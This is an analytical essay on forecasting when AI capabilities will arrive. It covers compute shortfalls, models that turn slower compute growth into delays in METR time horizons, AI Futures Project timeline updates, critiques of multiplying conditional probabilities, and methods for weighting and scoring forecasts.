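Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That is close to the lag expected from a fivefold compute deficit. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, also fits the efficiency trend. It was better than the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and used about a sixth of the training compute. If methods become three times more efficient each year, they would have become about seven times more efficient in that time.

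The close match could still be a coincidence, because other things affect the lag. Chinese developers were behind before the controls, and until October 2023 Nvidia could legally sell them slightly weakened versions of its best chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on some of these. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the chip bans were. But he also thought Chinese developers might need up to four times as much compute for the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient. A fivefold shortage of compute and a fourfold disadvantage in methods and data would together amount to a 20-fold deficit, which would imply a lag of over a year.

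Other factors make the lag look shorter. Chinese developers can read American research and train their models on the output of American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused some of them of training this way on a large scale. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, so their compute deficit may be smaller than official figures imply. A model can score close to the leaders on well-known tests but do worse on unfamiliar work. American developers also have stronger models than the ones they release, so comparisons of public models miss part of the gap.

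A discount of seven or eight months is reasonable for one developer that has a fifth of the leader's compute and can learn from the leader. If every developer had a fifth of the compute expected, the delay would probably be longer, because they would have no leader to copy and would have to discover the same methods themselves with fewer experiments. The discount also assumes that the developer's compute grows as fast as its rivals'. Under that condition, a fivefold deficit keeps Chinese developers about the same number of months behind, but they would fall further behind each year if their compute grew more slowly.

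## Converting slower compute growth into later dates

If compute growth slows for every developer, the delay grows over time, so distant capabilities slip further than near ones. To estimate how much later a capability will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how strongly progress depends on compute growth.

### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model for this purpose. It starts by making the time horizon $H$ depend only on effective compute:

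$$H = F(C \times G)$$

where $C$ is training compute, $G$ is algorithmic efficiency and $F$ is some unknown function. Efficiency improves through experiments:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = k\,K^{\lambda}\,G^{1-\beta}$$

Here $K$ is the compute spent on experiments, $\lambda$ is how much extra experiments help, $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and $k$ is a constant. Dividing both sides by $G$ gives a growth rate of $k K^{\lambda}/G^{\beta}$. If $K$ stopped growing, $G^{\beta}$ would keep rising and progress would gradually slow down. Efficiency can grow steadily only if $K^{\lambda}$ and $G^{\beta}$ rise at the same pace, which means that

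$$\text{growth rate of } G = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth rate of } K$$

For example, if $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.8 and experimental compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency grows threefold.

Now suppose that training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, which grows at a logarithmic rate $g$. The horizon then grows at the rate

$$g_H = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

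where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if $\varepsilon$ stayed constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The model leaves out researchers, so it assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress on a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with human researchers, using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

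### A test on two families of models

The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain models of several sizes built with the same methods. $G$ is therefore fixed within each family, and the model predicts that $\log H$ is linear in $\log C$, with the same slope for both families. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after also adjusting for how well each model's size was balanced against its training data.

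The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the horizon doubles every 7.4 months. This is close to the long-run doubling time of about six and a half months (196.5 days) that METR reported in January 2026.

The test covers only two model families, and neither had the reasoning training behind much of the progress since 2024. The line also levelled off slightly for the largest models. More seriously, the test holds methods fixed, so it can't show whether efficiency depends on experimental compute.

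### The projected delays and the 2026 evidence

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under these plans, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. The 50% time horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than the trend predicts. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts lower and has more growth left when the slowdown comes. There was weak evidence that the slope might flatten, and allowing for this raised the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

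So far, horizons have grown much faster than either path. If they had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, they would have reached a 40-hour working week around the start of 2028. They had reached roughly that level by November 2026. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month (about 167 hours) around the middle of 2027. That is about six years before the date in the slowdown projection, and before compute growth is due to slow.

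Compute growth had not sped up enough to explain this. With a slope of 0.45, doubling the horizon every 3.6 months would take about 160-fold growth in effective compute each year. If compute grew fourfold, efficiency would have to improve 40-fold. More likely, reasoning training made horizons respond more strongly to compute, or added progress that training compute doesn't capture. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, though perhaps less so outside mathematics and programming. The assumption of steady growth was therefore already doubtful when the paper appeared. The paper's argument for how slower compute growth delays progress may still hold, but its projected dates are outdated.

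OpenAI's spending plan is harder to check because the slowdown it implies is not due until about 2028. The projected delay grows from two years for a one-week horizon to four years for a one-month horizon. These milestones are about two doublings apart. Two doublings would take 14 months on the old trend, and about 38 months with the extra two years. To slow doublings that much, compute growth would have to fall from fourfold to roughly 1.7-fold a year. This is close to the 1.8-fold growth in the world's computing power that 150 GW for AI in 2030 would allow, so the plan looks reasonable for the industry as a whole. OpenAI could still fall short, since its revenue was below its internal target in the autumn.

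### A formula for the delay

The proportional rule gives a simple formula for other slowdowns. Suppose the horizon doubles every $d$ months while compute grows at the logarithmic rate $g_0$, and $n$ doublings remain when compute growth slows to $g_1$. Without the slowdown, these doublings would take $n \times d$ months. Afterwards each one takes $g_0/g_1$ times as long, so

$$\text{delay} = n \times d \times \left(\frac{g_0}{g_1} - 1\right)$$

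Six doublings would extend GPT-5's horizon to nearly a working month. At seven months each, they take 42 months if compute keeps growing fourfold a year. If growth falls to twofold a year, close to the path on which it halves, then $g_0/g_1 = \log 4/\log 2 = 2$ and the six doublings take 84 months, a delay of three and a half years.

Only doublings that remain when the slowdown begins count towards $n$. If four of the six were already complete by then, the delay would be 14 months instead of 42.

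### If methods improve without more compute

The 42-month delay assumes that slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress by the same proportion. Suppose instead that efficiency keeps tripling every year whatever happens to compute. If $a$ is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, the formula becomes

$$\text{delay} = n \times d \times \left(\frac{g_0 + a}{g_1 + a} - 1\right)$$

Effective compute then slows only from twelvefold to sixfold growth a year. Each doubling takes $\log 12/\log 6$, or 1.39, times as long, so the six doublings take about 58 months. The delay falls from 42 months to 16.

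About 60% of the discount therefore comes from this one assumption. That share is the same for any number of doublings and any doubling time, because both delays are proportional to $n \times d$. The assumption matters even more in a severe slowdown:

| Growth in compute | Months if efficiency depends fully on compute | Months if half of efficiency growth depends on it | Months if efficiency is independent |
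|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Twofold a year | 84 | 69 | 58 |
| 1.4-fold a year | 168 | 101 | 72 |
| None | Never | 190 | 95 |

Many past gains appeared only at large scale, but AI research labour seems to have sped up progress at Anthropic, so a value between the extremes is most plausible. The middle column is a reasonable default, but nobody has measured the share.

### Using the latest doubling time

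A faster trend shortens the wait and the delay in the same proportion. For six doublings:

| Doubling time | Months without a slowdown | Months with compute growth halved, efficiency fully dependent | Months with compute growth halved, efficiency independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 42 | 84 | 58 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, measured in January 2026) | 26 | 52 | 36 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 22 | 43 | 30 |

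Models with a one-week horizon are only about two doublings away from the one-month milestone, so six doublings is now too high an estimate. If compute growth halved today, the delay would be seven months if progress depends fully on compute and three months if it doesn't depend on compute at all. If the present pace continued until a slowdown in 2028, there would be no delay.

A slowdown in 2028 would matter more for tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. These are 5.6 doublings beyond a working week. Starting from November 2026, the one-year horizon would arrive at these dates:

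| Doubling time | No slowdown | Compute growth halves in 2028, efficiency independent | Compute growth halves in 2028, efficiency fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | October 2028 | February 2029 |
| 7 months | March 2030 | January 2031 | May 2032 |

Changing the doubling time moves the date by at least 20 months, while halving compute growth moves it by three to 26 months. The two are also connected, because the present pace may depend on reinforcement learning taking a growing share of compute. If it does, progress could slow to roughly the old rate even without a chip shortage, as the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts. A forecaster who thinks this likely should use the longer doubling time for the later doublings. If the recent acceleration instead came from something that needs no extra compute, the formula with threefold efficiency growth overstates the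 delay.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, includes AI's contribution to research in its AI Futures Model, whereas Whitfill and colleagues leave it out. Like Biological Anchors, the model estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires and when developers will have that much. The growth rate of effective compute depends on compute, the number of human researchers and how much of the research AI can do. A slowdown in chips therefore lowers the growth rate, and automating more of the research raises it.

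In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected that, leaving automation aside, slower growth in training compute and staff would slow progress. Automation would have to be substantial to offset this. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour, including AI's contribution, would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep horizons growing at the old pace. It would have to grow even faster if labour were harder to substitute for compute than that version assumes.

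The model's main milestone has been the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for reaching it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

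By August the forecasters were less satisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the second method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make programmers 20 times as fast. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives mid-2028. The August version also allowed for the time it takes to retrain models with better methods, which made very rapid acceleration less likely.

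The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

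Their separate methods gave a range of dates. Using only the model's simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. Using only those that also matched a smaller speed-up in May gave a later date. A simple extrapolation from AI company staff's own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity gave mid-2028. On most of these forecasts, a compute slowdown starting in 2028 would come too late to delay the milestone.

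The November forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate from one company. If extra compute for experiments caused much of the speed-up at Anthropic, slower compute growth would also weaken the effect of automation. The forecasters posted the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They could not explain with confidence why their earlier model had been so far off, so the November dates should be given a wide range.

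### Criticisms of the time horizon

The calculations with the delay formula treat every doubling of the horizon as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with models that let a task's difficulty for AI vary more freely with the time it takes a person. These models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's method did on all 12 measures they tried. In these models, doublings between two and 30 minutes took much less progress than those outside that range.

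The critique barely changes the estimated horizons of the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each AI's underlying ability on a scale that isn't in minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's horizons. The steady rise in METR's chart therefore seems to reflect a real rise in ability on its tasks, though it is less certain how to convert that ability into hours of human work.

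This uncertainty matters most for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond the roughly 30-hour tasks in the old set. If each doubling of task length beyond a week took twice as much progress as before, going from week-long to month-long tasks would take 14 months instead of seven, and any delay from scarce compute would also double. If difficulty instead levelled off, models could master month-long tasks almost as soon as week-long ones, and a compute slowdown would hardly delay them.

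Errors in the measured horizons have smaller effects on the dates. A horizon that is wrong by a factor $x$ shifts a date by $d \times \log_2 x$ months. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, which brings dates forward by one to two months at the current pace. The largest systematic error in that analysis, a factor of 2.3, shifts dates by about four months. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons, but the correction lowered them by no more than 20%, which delays dates by about a month. An error in the doubling time would shift dates more because it affects every remaining doubling. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if the people timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those timed on the easier ones.

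A much larger correction may be needed for real work. Naam compared extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the current pace and 35 months at the old one. Those doublings also add to $n$, so a compute slowdown would cause a longer delay for AI that can do such work. Naam also reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, which would make the wait longer still.

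The comparison is inexact because it sets an extrapolation against records of use, which partly depend on which tasks employees chose to give to AI. But Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. METR's horizons are a sensible starting point for programming tasks with automatic tests. An estimate about ordinary work inside a company should start from a much shorter horizon, and that change alone could delay the date further than a halving of compute growth would.

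## Combining the estimates into one forecast

A forecaster can't know in advance which compute path the industry will follow. Instead of choosing one, the forecaster can give each path a weight and average the results:

$$P(t) = w_1P_1(t) + w_2P_2(t) + w_3P_3(t)$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance that a capability arrives within $t$ months, each $w$ is the weight on one path, and $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ are the chances if the industry follows path 1, 2 or 3. The weights add up to 100%.

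### Weighting the compute paths

Take the earlier example of six doublings from GPT-5's time horizon. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, they take 42 months on the trend, 84 if compute growth halves and 168 if it falls to a quarter. With weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, the mean is

$$0.60 \times 42 + 0.25 \times 84 + 0.15 \times 168 \approx 71 \text{ months}$$

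The median, the point at which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, is still 42 months, because the trend path has more than half the weight. The slower paths add 29 months to the mean, 19 of them from the path with only 15% of the weight.

Uncertainty about growth lengthens the tail because arrival time is inversely proportional to the growth rate. Growth 50% above the trend would bring arrival forward by 14 months, but growth 50% below it would delay arrival by 42. The AI Futures Project gives a similar reason for the long tail in its forecasts. It expects compute and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

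With exact arrival dates, the median jumps from 42 to 84 months as soon as the weight on the trend falls below 50%. This jump is artificial, since nobody knows the date exactly even for a given path. The last column below assumes that dates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction:

| Trend | Halved growth | Quartered growth | Mean (months) | Median, exact dates | Median, uncertain dates |
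|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 10% | 61 | 42 | 49 |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 71 | 42 | 56 |
| 45% | 40% | 15% | 78 | 84 | 66 |

A realistic forecast with the 60% weighting makes the median about a third later, but the time by which the capability has a 90% chance of arriving more than doubles, from 71 months on the trend path alone to about 157 months.

The right weights depend on when the capability is due. Chips, power and money seem sufficient to sustain roughly the present pace until about 2028, so the trend should probably get more than 60% of the weight for a capability due in 2027. For one that is due in 2031 and depends on total compute, halved growth should probably get the largest weight.

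The three paths also leave out progress faster than the trend, which is what happened. Fifteen months after GPT-5 came out, AI had completed about four of the six doublings, compared with only two on the trend path. METR's November findings similarly surprised the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the trend path to a 21-month path would lower the mean only to 69 months and leave the median at 42, but would allow for an early arrival that the original forecast ruled out.

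For tasks that take a person a year, the same weights now imply a fairly small discount. Suppose horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until any slowdown begins in 2028. Horizons then reach one year in July 2028 if the trend continues, in February 2029 if growth halves and in April 2030 if it quarters. The weighted mean is about five months after the trend date. With a seven-month doubling time, the mean would be about 18 months later.

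### Adding the chance of a missing method

These weights cover only compute. A forecaster should add a separate chance, $m$, that the capability also needs a method nobody has found:

$$P(t) = C(t)\,\bigl[(1-m) + m\,M(t)\bigr]$$

$C(t)$ is the chance that there is enough compute within $t$ months, and $M(t)$ is the chance that someone finds the method by then. The formula treats the two as independent.

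In the original example, $C$ is 60% at 42 months. For $M$, the Lindy rule gives a 28% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within those 42 months. If $m$ is 20%, the chance of arrival by then falls from 60% to 51%. If $m$ is 30%, it falls to 47%, and the median moves to seven years even though the compute weights haven't changed.

When delays run at the same time, a forecast should use the longest one rather than their sum. If developers need five years to find a method and two years to get enough chips, and both waits start now, the capability is five years away. The average wait under the Lindy rule is infinite, so a forecast that includes the rule has no useful mean. The median and the chances of arrival by several dates are better summaries.

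Forecasters can combine different methods in the same way. In August, Lifland and colleagues used a weighted mixture of three methods, based on time horizons, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three gave nearly the same date. But Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasters would be. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

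Another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, to allow for problems the model might have missed. An adjustment like this is a reasonable way to allow for unidentified bottlenecks, provided the forecaster doesn't also subtract separately for each possible bottleneck.

### Multiplying many conditions

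Some forecasts instead list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They submitted the essay to a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it have been met:

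| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay AI past 2043 | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI don't | 90% |
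| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that even 3% would be hard to justify. Their estimate would rise only to 0.9% if there were certain to be enough chips and power.

A commenter on the essay objected that several conditions are likely to occur together. For example, if AI becomes cheap to run, companies have more reason to build chips and power plants. When conditions tend to occur together, the chance of meeting all of them is higher than the product of their separate chances.

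Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection, which is why each of their probabilities is conditional on the earlier ones. Their estimates for chips and power show how much this matters. They put the chance of having enough silicon wafers at 51% and of having enough power at 57%. If these were independent, the chance of having both would be 29%. If enough wafers always meant enough power, it would be 51%. They chose 46%, near the top of that range, because AI that needs fewer chips also needs less power.

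Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, but people find those probabilities hard to estimate. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the resulting mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) discusses his main example. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of less than 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's calculation implied a 25% chance, but the chance implied by prediction markets was 74%. Silver had apparently not allowed for how much four successes would reveal about Trump's support.

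If AI could already do nearly all work for under $25 an hour, investors would have an enormous incentive to pay for chips and power. A 46% chance of enough supply by 2043 then looks low, although there might still be too little time if the cheap AI arrived only in 2041.

A different objection is that some of the conditions aren't necessary. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, and more chips for worse algorithms. He compared the essay's method to estimating the chance that five random numbers have an above-average sum by calculating the chance that all five are above average. That gives 1 in 32, when the right answer is one half. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because the calculation still counts every case with any below-average number as a failure.

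Christiano also asked whether a war would make such AI impossible or merely harder to build. Sanders replied that most wars would not delay it beyond 2043, and that the 70% was the chance that none would. Christiano answered that war was then a reason to forecast a later date, and that the list should also include reasons to forecast an earlier one. Another commenter suggested three, including an international race to build AI. If each had a 5% chance of bringing the AI by 2043 when it would otherwise have come later, the estimate would rise from 0.4% to over 14%.

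Both sides agreed that they differed mainly on how fast AI would improve itself. Sanders said that if AI speeds up its own development a lot, the essay's probabilities are too low and it treats them as too independent. METR's finding about Anthropic is evidence for Christiano's view, but it has little bearing on whether there will be cheap robots, which the essay's definition also requires.

A forecaster who expects several bottlenecks should model total progress and let each shortage reduce it. They should multiply probabilities only for inputs that have no substitute, and each probability should be conditional on the earlier requirements being met.

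### Other common errors

Forecasters often count a constraint twice by applying a discount for it when the past trend already includes it. The trend already includes a constraint if that constraint existed throughout the years used to fit it. Halstead considered whether AI's poor judgement and imperfect alignment might hold back the automation of programming, and noted that this "should already be priced into the uplift trend". These weaknesses would justify a further discount only if judgement and alignment can't improve as fast as AI's technical skills. The same test applies to the shortage of advanced memory, which has lasted since 2023 while AI improved quickly.

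A forecast that converts a chip shortage directly into a delay, without accounting for better methods, is probably ignoring substitutes. In the six-doublings example, continued algorithmic progress would remove more than half of the delay. Some lasting bottlenecks in other technologies had no good substitute, so a forecaster has to check whether a substitute exists in each case.

The easiest way to spot a forecast that treats a delay as a stop is to ask for a second, later date. Someone who gives AI a low chance of doing something by 2030 because power is scarce should give a much higher chance for 2035, unless they have another reason for pessimism. Sanders passes this test, with 0.4% for 2043, a quick guess of 3% for 2053, and 41% for 2100. Sanders also expects the chance in any given year to fall eventually, because a very long wait would suggest that something hard to find was still missing.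 That reasoning makes sense for a missing method, but much less for chips, since factories keep adding to the supply.

The opposite error is to put almost all the weight on the trend because earlier warnings were wrong. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next attempt a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success after $n$ failures and no successes. After ten failed warnings, the next would still have an 8% chance of being right. If most of the ten came from the same few years and so were worth only about three independent warnings, the chance would be 20%. Even an 8% weight on the slowest path adds ten months to the mean in the example.

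### Five quantities to watch

A forecaster can decide in advance what evidence would change the weights. These thresholds are rules of thumb based on the compute paths and on what those paths would cost:

| Quantity | Recent value | Raise the discount if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | 3.6 months | It exceeds 7 months | It stays below 4 months through 2027 |
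| Yearly growth in the world's total AI computing power | About 3.3-fold since 2022 | It falls below 1.8-fold | It is still above 2.5-fold in 2028 |
| Power added for AI chips | About 23 GW in 2026 | Below 26 GW in 2027 | Above 40 GW in 2027 |
| Growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate | About fourfold in 2026 | Below 1.5-fold a year | Above threefold a year |
| Speed-up of progress at Anthropic, as METR measures it | About twofold | Below 1.3-fold | Above threefold |

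The doubling time is a better guide than the horizon itself because, as ErnestScribbler found, it hardly depends on how one treats the human completion times. But one can't tell from it why progress has slowed. If horizons take longer to double while computing power grows as before, the likely cause is a missing method or a problem with the tests, so the forecaster should raise $m$ instead of the weight on slow compute paths.

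A forecast based on revenue growth needs at least a year of data. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. By the autumn, the rate had fallen to about twofold. A forecast updated every quarter would have risen and fallen sharply within a year.

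Lifland and colleagues report that METR considers a factor of 1.3 to 3 plausible, and the last row uses that range. A new estimate within the range should change the forecast only slightly. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about it.

### An update with numbers

Suppose the world's AI computing power grows less than 1.8-fold in 2027. The forecaster first estimates how likely that result would be on each path, then multiplies by the old weight and rescales so that the new weights add up to 100%:

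| Path | Old weight | Chance of this result | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 60% | 20% | 12% | 31% |
| Growth halves | 25% | 60% | 15% | 38% |
| Growth quarters | 15% | 80% | 12% | 31% |

In the example of six doublings, if computing power grows less than 1.8-fold, the mean rises from 71 to 97 months, counted from the original starting date, and the median with exact dates rises from 42 to 84. If it grows at least 1.8-fold, the weights become 79%, 16% and 5%, and the mean falls to 55 months. The first result has a 39% chance and the second 61%. The average of the two means, weighted by these chances, is still 71 months, as it should be before the result is known.

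Developers who can't get power will buy fewer chips, so the chip and power figures may reflect the same shortage. They should not count as two separate pieces of evidence, because updating once for each would shift the weights too far.

People can also disagree about how likely the evidence was on each path. After METR's report on Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that many people remain sceptical. If Patel and the sceptics each filled in a table like this one, they could see whether they disagreed about the starting weights or about what the report showed.

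### Scoring the forecast

For a yes-or-no question, a common measure is the Brier score:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* includes questions about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, so the average score was

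$$\frac{0.4^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.35^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

That is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category.

To score a discount, a forecaster needs to record the probability both with and without it. Suppose they give a capability a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, then lower this to 60% because chips are scarce. If the capability arrives by then, the original forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the discounted one 0.16, where lower is better. If it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.36. Over many such forecasts, the discount improves the average score if fewer than 75% of the capabilities arrive on time.

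The forecaster should also score the compute prediction separately. If the chip shortage happened but the capability arrived on time, the forecaster misjudged how compute affects capability. If the capability came late while chips were plentiful, the discounted forecast scores well even though a chip shortage didn't cause the delay.

Forecasters can also take a detailed scenario with many dated predictions and measure how fast events move compared with it. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, something the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 32. The result depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

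A forecast needs clear rules for deciding what happened. Cotra had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored ten of her predictions early because this one seemed clearly wrong, but on closer inspection the outcome was more ambiguous. Tests can also change. The 2025 result for machine learning research in Epoch AI's comparison covers only five of the test's seven tasks. For a time-horizon forecast, the rules should specify the task set, the success rate, and what happens if METR replaces the tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so a forecast for 2028 should also specify a second measure to use if the first stops working.
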